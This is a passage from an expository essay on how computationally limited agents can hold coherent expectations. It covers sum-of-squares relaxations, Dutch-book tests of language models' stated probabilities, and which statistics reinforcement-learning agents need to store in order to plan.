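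A lower expectation is the highest price an agent will surely pay for a gamble. If the gambles an agent has accepted do not in fact commit it to a sure loss, the lower expectation it calculates with sums of squares is provably never higher than the correct one. For example, suppose an agent knows nothing about the committee and wants a safe price for the sum of the three products. The correct lower expectation is −1, but with degree-2 checks the agent gets −1.5, so it demands 1.5 to take on a claim that it could safely take for 1. The agent misses some good deals as a result, but its caution never loses it money.

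An agent with limited computation can be extremely cautious. Suppose it estimates both x and x² at 1. Then x has no variance, so x must be 1 and x⁴ must be 1 too. But with checks of degree 4, the agent can find no upper limit for x⁴. Stating the range of x fixes this. Benavoli and colleagues show that, for variables confined to a suitably described bounded region, the calculated lower expectation of any polynomial approaches the correct value, if that value is finite, as the degree of the checks rises.

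A low degree is often enough. If the agent knows the means and variances of two quantities, degree 2 already gives the exact limits on their covariance. Benavoli and colleagues used the buying and selling prices of 22 options on the S&P 500 share index from 3 October 2017 to calculate the range of probabilities that the index would finish above any given level a month later. Their method gave the same ranges as a linear programme over a fine grid of possible index values, but such a grid is practical only when there are few variables.

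### Consistency among neighbours

People who build *graphical models*, which represent variables as points and direct dependencies as lines between them, often use a different relaxation. The agent stores a small table of probabilities for each connected pair of variables and requires only that the tables agree on any variable they share. If one table gives x = 1 a probability of 0.5, every other table that includes x must also give it 0.5.

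This *local consistency* is enough if the lines never form a loop, because we can then build a full distribution by multiplying the pair tables together and dividing by the probabilities of the variables they share. It can fail if there is a loop. For example, the committee members form a triangle, and an agent could say that each pair is certain to disagree. Each table is a proper distribution and gives each member an equal chance of voting either way, but at least two of the three members must vote the same way.

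Degree-2 checks would catch that mistake, because the agent's expectation of (x + y + z)² would be 3 − 6 = −3, even though a square can't be negative. But pair tables catch some mistakes that degree-2 checks miss. Suppose the agent's expectations of x, y and xy are all −1/2. These values pass every degree-2 check, yet they imply that x and y are both 1 with probability (1 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2)/4 = −1/8.

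The choice of coherence check also affects what an agent can infer. Suppose its expectation is 0 for each vote and −1/2 for the products xy and yz, and it has no view about zx. To stay coherent, its expectation for zx must be between 0 and 1. Degree-2 checks allow anything from −1/2 to 1, and pair tables allow anything from −1 to 1.

Dragonevskiy restates local consistency as a limit on traders. If a trader may bet on at most k related statements at a time, the largest profit it can guarantee equals the worst violation of coherence within any permitted group of k statements. For a fixed k, a computer can check this in polynomial time. A trader limited to pairs cannot exploit the agent that expects every product to be −1/2, but a trader who can combine three bets can. Dragonevskiy concludes that an agent with limited computation can only be coherent to some degree.

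### Are these states beliefs, or only bounds?

A *clique* is a set of points in a network that are all joined to each other. Barak's essay *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* describes a network of n points whose unique largest clique has n^0.49 members, and considers the probability that point 17 belongs to it. The network already determines the answer, so an observer who can see all of it but cannot find the clique has only logical uncertainty. With 10,000 points, the clique has about 91 members, so 0.9% would be a sensible initial degree of belief that point 17 is one of them.

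Barak hopes that in some cases the intermediate state of the best algorithm describes what every observer with similar computing power knows. *Proofs, beliefs and algorithms through the lens of Sum of Squares* (Barak and Steurer, 2016) illustrates this with a clique hidden in a random network. The algorithm first treats all the points alike. With more time, it makes its values consistent with stronger proof systems. The values eventually identify the clique without any new information, much as a person can make up their mind by thinking.

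A sceptic can answer that a belief should be about some way the world could be. In the committee example, the agent is certain, according to its numbers, that the three votes add up to 0, but no possible combination of votes does. The agent also cannot imagine a typical outcome by drawing one at random, because there is no distribution to draw from. *SUM-OF-SQUARES method and approximation algorithms I*, a set of lecture slides, recommends designing an algorithm as if a real distribution existed, then checking that the design used only properties that pseudo-expectations share. This is good engineering advice, but following it doesn't require thinking that anybody believes the numbers.

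Whether −1.5 is safe depends on how the agent uses it. By the theorem of Benavoli and colleagues, it is safe as a limit on what the agent will surely pay. If the agent will instead trade in either direction at −1.5, it loses money to anyone who knows that three odd numbers have an odd sum. An estimate of 4.5 for an uncomputed digit of pi also loses to a better-informed trader, but it is right on average over many such digits. Passing the checks does not give a pseudo-expectation that kind of support, and usually many others pass them too. So it seems best to treat pseudo-expectations as bounds unless there is a separate reason, such as a good record on similar problems, to use one as an estimate.

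In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Dealing with Uncertainty in Quantum Mechanics* (2025), De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues compare a partial state of belief to a set of premises in logic, which supports some conclusions and leaves other questions open. In their view, insisting on a precise probability for everything is like insisting that a reasonable set of premises must settle every question. On that view, if a limited agent can calculate only bounds, those bounds are a perfectly good state of belief.

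Benavoli's group applied the theory to quantum mechanics. *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)* (2019) uses computationally limited coherence to explain entanglement, and *Quantum indistinguishability through exchangeable desirable gambles* (2021) describes quantum mechanics as a theory of algorithmic rationality. A quantum experiment permits only some gambles, and the agent counts as coherent as long as the gambles it accepts do not commit it to a sure loss of 1. Whether odd-looking beliefs lead to a loss depends on which bets someone can actually place.

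### Language models as bettors

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Those probabilities always add up to 1, but they are probabilities of text, not of events such as floods. To get a probability for a flood, a tester has to ask the model about it, and then either read off the probability of the token "yes" or take the figure the model writes in its answer. Each question is a separate text, and nothing in the calculation forces the probabilities obtained for a flood and for no flood to add up to 1.

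*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the failures by betting against models' stated probabilities, as the opponent does in de Finetti's argument. Each of 15 models received the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and was asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combined into 14 events, and each question went to a fresh session with no access to the others. A linear programme then found the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per $1 of total stake. This profit equals the smallest number x for which the answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most x. The study covered 100 combinations of share and date and used 365,100 answers.

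In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who staked a third of a dollar on each of three bets would gain about 1.1 cents whatever happened to the share.

GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents of that loss. The worst model, Mistral Small 3.2, lost about 20 cents. Coherence varied about a hundredfold between models, but their accuracy was similar, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate.

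In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, losses were larger when questions linked two shares or two days, and when the same number of questions were more closely related. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, and some increased losses about tenfold. Losses rose significantly when the person asking mentioned that they had drunk coffee or that a phone battery was at 70%. In all, 95% of answers were identical in all five attempts, so the incoherence was mostly systematic rather than random, and averaging repeated answers helped only a little.

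When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one request, the losses almost disappeared. The model could make its answers agree when it received the questions together. This resembles Gaifman's proposal that a limited agent should be coherent over the sentences it is currently considering. Coherence of this kind is of little use to people who ask the model one question at a time.

Andrews and Sarkar describe an earlier test by Paleka and colleagues (2025), who checked selected relations between a model's forecasts, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. They also showed that incoherent forecasts can be changed so that their average accuracy across the events improves whatever happens, which is an instance of accuracy dominance. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) separates three requirements: a model should give the same probability to two descriptions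 of the same event, never rate an event as less likely than a special case of it, and give exhaustive alternatives probabilities that add up to 1. The paper records only whether a sure loss exists, because a trader can make any such loss arbitrarily large by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by fixing the total stake.

### Agreement between different wordings

Dragonevskiy tested four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on statements about capitals, mountains, ages and invented objects, taking the probabilities from the first token of each answer. Some questions asked for "yes" or "no" in Russian and others for "true" or "false" in English, so a trader could buy a statement under one wording and sell it under the other.

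| Model | Median sure profit within one format | Mean sure profit across two formats | Statements with cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Within one format, the profits were below the 0.05 threshold that Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. Most of the incoherence was between formats. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but the median profit on comparisons of mountains and rivers was 0.43 to 0.48 per unit staked, close to the maximum of 0.5.

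A low score can also be misleading. The 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, and such extreme probabilities make many of these tests easy to pass. Andrews and Sarkar similarly point out that a forecaster who is sure every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent but useless.

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why a model's probabilities differ between wordings of the same statement. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from people who assert a statement and half from people who deny it. The first group writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will assert the statement with probability 0.7 in formal writing and 0.3 in casual writing. A trader who buys at 30p from the casual version and sells at 70p to the formal one gains 40p, whether or not the statement is true. More training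 text would not help, because the model is already predicting as well as possible. Style is good evidence about the author of a text, but asking the same question in a different style gives no new evidence about the answer.

If this is right, training has to reward agreement between wordings directly. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader limited to two statements. In half of the first runs, the model became coherent but inaccurate, for instance by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Adding a penalty for wrong answers on known facts largely prevented this. With both penalties, the median profit from betting on a statement and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained on facts alone, and the average profit across formats was 0.041 instead of 0.116. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85%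 and 83%. The penalty for wrong answers accounted for some of the improvement on negations but none of it across formats. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs with the same settings collapsed.

### Coherence over time and between answers

A model's current estimate should also equal the average of the estimates it expects to hold later, as a logical inductor's does in the long run. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can lose if it fails this test. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the model's current probability and its expected later probability. A trader who deals with the model before and after it updates can take up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth for certain, which is a fifth if D is 0.25. Most learning systems do not update by exact conditioning, so they can fail the test even if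 every individual prediction is accurate. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports an earlier finding that modern language models fail it in simple experiments with coin-like and normally distributed data.

The same requirement applies to answers given at one time. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of heart disease. In separate answers, it gives a test a 50% chance of being positive, and puts the risk at 60% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. Those answers imply a risk of 40%, which conflicts with the original 30%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test of this kind for the beliefs that language models report. It tests separately whether the models act on those beliefs, since an agent can sincerely act on beliefs that do not form a probability distribution. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026)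 cites earlier work in which models reported their uncertainty accurately but made choices inconsistent with it. A model's stated probability may therefore be a poor guide to the expectation on which it acts.

Andrews and Sarkar and Dragonevskiy asked only about events, so their results leave open whether a model's stated expectations match its stated probabilities. This would be simple to test directly. Suppose there will be between 0 and 3 storms next month, and a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to at least one, at least two and three storms. The number of storms equals the number of these events that occur, so its expectation must be the sum of their probabilities, 1.1. If the model gave 1.4 when asked for the average number of storms in a new session, a trader could sell it a claim paying 1 per storm for 1.4, buy from it three tickets, each paying 1 if one of the events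 occurs, for a total of 1.1, and keep 0.3 however many storms there were.

The quantity in such a test would need known limits. In the experiment with share returns, the lowest and highest ranges had no outer limit, so if the model gave both some probability, any average return would have been consistent with its answers. A mismatch would show only that at least one answer was wrong. To learn whether models estimate quantities better than they estimate the probabilities behind them, a tester would have to compare both kinds of answer with what happened.

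## Which expectations does an agent need for planning?

The agent in the theory of bounded inductive rationality stores a single reward estimate for the option it takes. Planning requires more, because the value of an action depends on the situations it may lead to. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act, have proved theorems that partly answer how much of a distribution an agent must store.

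At each step, the agent is in some *state*. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to another state, partly by chance. A *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the total reward from then on, and it usually counts a reward t steps ahead at γᵗ times its size, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. Values satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

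V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. An agent can therefore improve its estimate for one state by using its estimates for the states that may follow. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most reinforcement learning algorithms model only the expectation of the return.

### Planning with the average next state

To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts what an action will lead to. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas et al., 2019) compares three kinds. A *distribution model* gives the probability of every possible next state, a *sample model* draws one next state at random, and an *expectation model* predicts only the average next state. If m numbers, called *features*, describe a state, the expectation model outputs m numbers, far fewer than a full distribution can require.

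An average seems to discard too much, but sometimes it discards nothing that matters. Suppose the agent's value function is linear in the features, so that V(s) = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ. Expectations add and scale, so

E[V(s′)] = w₁E(x₁′) + … + wₘE(xₘ′).

The right-hand side uses only the average next features, so planning with the expectation model gives exactly the same updates as planning with the full distribution, as Wan and colleagues prove.

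The equality fails for other value functions. Suppose the state is a single number s, and an action leads to 1 or −1 with equal chance, so the average next state is 0. If V(s) = s, an agent that applies V to this average gets the correct expected value, 0. If V(s) = s², the agent still gets 0, but the correct expected value is 1 because both possible next states have value 1.

The agent can fix this by adding s² as a feature, much as a Bayes linear analyst adds squares to the list. The model then predicts an average of 1 for s², and the value is linear in the new features. Wan and colleagues give a similar example in which two yes-or-no features each occur with probability 0.5 but never together. The agent cannot tell from the two averages that the features never occur together, but it can tell from the average of a third feature, "both occur". The method saves effort only if the agent can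 leave out most such combinations.

An agent that plans with an expectation model needs a linear value function, but its model can be nonlinear. In a two-state example, Wan and colleagues planned with the best model that predicts the next features as a linear function of the current ones. The value function's single weight was 0.953, compared with 8.89 when learned from real experience. The best unrestricted expectation model gives the same result as real experience if the agent plans from states in the same proportions as it encountered them.

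Choosing between actions can also break linearity. Suppose the agent will arrive at a state s, which is either 1 or −1, and then choose between one action worth s and another worth −s. In either state the better action is worth 1, but at the average state, 0, both actions appear to be worth 0. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that, for this reason, an agent cannot plan correctly in a stochastic environment by applying linear estimates of action values to an average state. It has to store state values instead. In the example, both states are worth 1, so a constant function, which is linear, gives the correct value at the average state.

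### Models that are right where it matters

An expectation model is one case of a more general idea. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited memory should judge a model by the calculations it will use the model for. Given a set of policies and a set of functions of the state, they call two models *value equivalent* if both produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

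The farmer's three summers illustrate the definition. The true probabilities of a fine summer, a wet summer and a flood are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected crop is 7. A model with probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 also gives 10 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 7. All three of its probabilities are wrong, but it is equivalent to the truth for a farmer who cares only about the crop. If the farmer also cares about the insurance payout, the model is no longer equivalent, because its expected payout is 1.67 instead of 1. Only the true distribution gets both expectations right because, as before, the two expectations are enough to recover the whole distribution.

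Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a policy or function can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. Adding a weighted sum of functions already on the list leaves the set unchanged. So if an agent's value function is linear in its features, a model with the right expectations for those features is as good for that agent as the true model.

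The usual way to learn a model is to choose the one that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it devotes limited capacity to details the agent will never use. They compared it with training for value equivalence on a four-room maze, a catching game and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when they severely restricted the models' capacity. They also conjecture that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model and plans with it.

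The saving lasts only while the agent's purposes stay the same. A farmer who used the model above to buy flood insurance would pay far too much for it. The value-equivalent model gives a definite probability of a flood, and nothing in the model shows that this number is arbitrary. With only the estimate of 7 for the crop, the farmer would at least know that the probability of a flood was still undetermined.

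### Learning the spread of returns

In *distributional reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the agent learns the whole distribution of the return, not just its mean. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) replaces the Bellman equation with a statement that the return G from a state has the same distribution as r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state.

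Their program, C51, keeps a histogram of possible returns for each action in each state. To update a histogram, it takes the one for the next state, multiplies the returns by γ, adds the reward and moves the probability to the nearest values on a fixed list. It still chooses the action with the highest mean. On Atari 2600 games, a standard test, it did considerably better than DQN, an earlier program that learned only means, and it set records on a number of games. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) then introduced a program that significantly outperformed C51. It learns *quantiles*, the values below which the return falls with given probabilities. The median, for example, is the quantile for a probability of one half.

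It is puzzling that learning the rest of the distribution helps an agent that acts only on the mean. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that distributions might make predictions steadier, make the network easier to train, or give it more to learn from. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) examined these explanations by imagining two agents with identical experience, one that learns means and one that learns distributions.

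If the agents keep a separate table entry for each action in each state, the second agent gains nothing by learning the distribution. Suppose both move a tenth of the way towards each new result. The first replaces its mean with 0.9 times the old mean plus 0.1 times the new result. The second mixes its old distribution with the new result in the same proportions, so its mean stays equal to the first agent's. Lyle and colleagues prove that, for common update rules, the two agents' means are equal after every step, so they choose the same actions. The same is true of many agents whose values are linear in features. Where the two agents behave differently, learning the distribution can make performance worse.

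The gains therefore seem to depend on neural networks. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains how they could arise. A network that learns distributions has to distinguish a state that always gives a reward of 5 from one that gives 0 or 10 with equal chance, which a network that learns only means does not need to do. This richer representation may help the network elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the distribution is an aid to training, and the Atari results are weak evidence that an agent needs one to choose actions. Animals may use the same aid. *Learning to Play* describes experiments in which dopamine levels in mice corresponded to the predictions of distributional algorithms.

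### Which statistics can an agent update exactly?

A program cannot store an arbitrary distribution in full, so it keeps a finite list of statistics. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) asked which lists are *Bellman closed*. This is their term for a list that lets an agent, in any environment, calculate the statistics for one state exactly from the rewards and the same statistics for the states that follow.

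The mean is closed on its own, by the Bellman equation. The expected square of the return is closed only together with the mean, because for a given reward r and next state

E[(r + γG)²] = r² + 2rγE(G) + γ²E(G²).

The agent then averages this over the possible rewards and next states. Higher powers expand in the same way, so the expectations of the first K powers, called the first K *moments*, are always closed.

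Rowland and colleagues prove that any finite closed list of statistics carries the same information as the first L moments, for some L, if each statistic is the expectation of some function of the return. Because the list is closed, the agent must be able to write h(r + γx) as a constant plus a weighted sum of the functions on the list, for every function h on the list and every r. The functions must therefore belong to a family that consists of all weighted sums of finitely many functions and contains every shift of its members. By a theorem from 1970, only powers, exponentials and their products can form such a family. Discounting then eliminates the exponentials, since it turns e^(λx) into e^(λγx), then into e^(λγ²x), and so on without end.

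A finite list of probabilities fails this test. To find the probability that the return exceeds 10 when the next reward is 3, the agent needs the probability that the later return exceeds 7/γ. Other rewards require other thresholds, and no finite list contains them all. So in this case, an agent with limited memory has a reason to store expectations of quantities instead of probabilities of events.

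Quantiles fail for another reason, which is that the median returns of the possible next states do not determine the overall median. Suppose the agent moves to state A with probability 0.4 and to state B with probability 0.6, and A always pays 4. If B always pays 6, the overall median is 6. Now suppose B pays 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B's own median is still 6, but the agent now receives 6 only 36% of the time, and the overall median falls to 4. Means avoid this problem because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that adding more statistics cannot make a list that includes quantiles closed. It also finds closed statistics that are not expectations, such as the largest possible return.

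An agent that stores quantiles may get the mean wrong. In an example from Rowland and colleagues, one action's reward has a long upper tail and a mean of 1. The other action's reward is 1.85 minus a draw from the same distribution, so its mean is 0.85. If the agent stores the 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 quantiles of each reward and averages them, it estimates the means as about 0.89 and 0.96 and chooses the worse action.

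Rowland and colleagues therefore proposed storing *expectiles*. An expectile is the estimate that minimizes expected squared error when overestimates and underestimates are weighted differently. With equal weights, it is the mean. Across 57 Atari games, their program with 11 expectiles had a substantially higher average score than one with 200 quantiles, though they ran each program only three times. They suspect that getting the mean right was part of the reason for the higher score.

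The statistics in a list that is not closed can still be nearly right. For a histogram with K values, Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error in the stored statistics, which lie between 0 and 1, is at most γ/(2(1 − γ)(K − 1)). With 51 values, this bound is 0.09 when γ = 0.9 but 0.99 when γ = 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the bound to 0.05 when γ = 0.99 takes about 1,000 values. In practice, the errors are often much smaller than the bound.

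The theorem still constrains new designs. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists current ways around it, including learning quantiles and expectiles together and storing a set of sample returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) trains a generative network to represent all the quantiles at once. *φTD* (2026) uses the *characteristic function*, which consists of the expectations of cos(tG) and sin(tG) for every number t. These expectations determine the whole distribution, and they have a simple update rule in which the values at t depend on the next state's values at γt. But the sequence t, γt, γ²t and so on never ends, so the agent needs a function instead of a finite list.

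### One forecast for many decisions

The number of expectations an agent needs also depends on how many different decisions it will base on them. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a retailer who forecasts demand for an item before knowing its wholesale price. The item sells for £1, and unsold stock is worthless.

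Suppose the wholesale price turns out to be 60p a unit and the expected demand is half a truckload. If demand is certain to be half a truckload, the retailer should order exactly that. If demand is equally likely to be nothing or a full truckload, each unit costs 60p and brings in 50p on average, so the retailer should order nothing. The mean is the same in both cases, so the mean alone doesn't determine the best order. The best order depends on a quantile of demand, and the wholesale price determines which quantile.

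Gopalan and colleagues call a list of expectations *sufficient* for a family of losses if it determines a nearly best action for every loss in the family. For a squared loss like de Finetti's penalty, the expectations of the outcome y and y² are enough. Other families require more expectations. Suppose y lies between 0 and 1, the agent will accept an extra loss of up to ε, and it knows only that losses change no faster than y does. It then needs about 1/ε expectations, and the probabilities that y falls in each of 1/ε narrow intervals are enough.

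The main result concerns losses that, like the retailer's, are also *convex* in the outcome, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. About 1/ε^(2/3) expectations are enough for these losses, and no list can be much shorter. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 expectations instead of 1,000. The proof builds every convex loss from hinge functions, which are flat up to some point and then rise in a straight line. The list includes only some of the hinges, and a small set of other functions approximates the gaps between them.

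The time needed to train their forecaster grows exponentially with the length of the list, so a shorter list matters a great deal here. If the forecaster predicts several moments separately, its predictions may also be incoherent, meaning that no distribution has them all. Gopalan and colleagues deal with this by requiring *calibration*, which means that across the occasions when the forecaster outputs a particular list, the actual averages must be close to the numbers in that list. The predicted numbers are then approximately the expectations of a real distribution, even though the forecaster never constructs one.

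### Goals that depend on risk

The strongest reason to store more than the mean return is that some agents care about risk. A farmer may prefer a certain income of 7 to an even chance of 0 or 14. One common goal is to maximise the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average return in, say, the worst 10% of cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists robotics, finance, networking and drone control as fields where such goals matter. In healthcare, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system to keep the distributions of outcomes similar for clinically similar patients, a goal that can't be expressed with a mean alone.

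One might expect an agent with the full distribution of future returns to handle any such goal. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it cannot if it plans in the standard way, working backwards from the last step and fixing the best action in each state. They consider a limited number of steps without discounting. Apart from goals that rank policies in the same way, the only continuous goals this method always optimises are the mean and the *exponential utilities*,

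(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

which are cautious when λ is negative. Ordinary planning with single numbers can already optimise all of these, so here the distribution adds nothing. Conditional value at risk and quantiles are both beyond the method.

Suppose the farmer must have at least 10 by the end of the year to keep the farm, and the last decision is between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The farmer should take the certain 5 after earning 5 already, but gamble after earning nothing. Knowing the full distribution of both options is therefore not enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on past earnings. Past earnings don't affect the choice when the farmer maximizes the mean, because they add the same amount to every option, or when the farmer maximizes an exponential utility, because they multiply exp(λG) by the same factor for every option.

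Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a *stock* to the state, which is a running total of the agent's past rewards, rescaled when there is discounting. The agent plans with distributions for each combination of state and stock. It can then optimise conditional value at risk or stay as close as possible to a target, even with discounting and no limit on the number of steps. Their guarantee for optimising the probability of passing a threshold holds only when the number of steps is limited. In the Atari game Pong, the researchers could get a single trained agent to reach a range of final scores by changing its initial stock.

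For a single fixed goal, the agent may need only expectations even here. The farmer could treat the year as bringing no reward until the end, then a reward of 1 for having at least 10. For each state and running total, the farmer would store one number, the expectation of that final reward. If the farmer has already earned 5, it is 1 for the certain option and 0.5 for the gamble, and if the farmer has earned nothing, it is 0 and 0.5. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to redesign rewards in this way, but they also show that ordinary planning with a stock cannot optimise every goal that distributional planning can. A distribution is also more useful if the goal may change. If the bank raises the figure to 12, a farmer who has stored only the chance of reaching 10 has to start again, but one who has stored the distribution of income under the current plan can read off the new chance.
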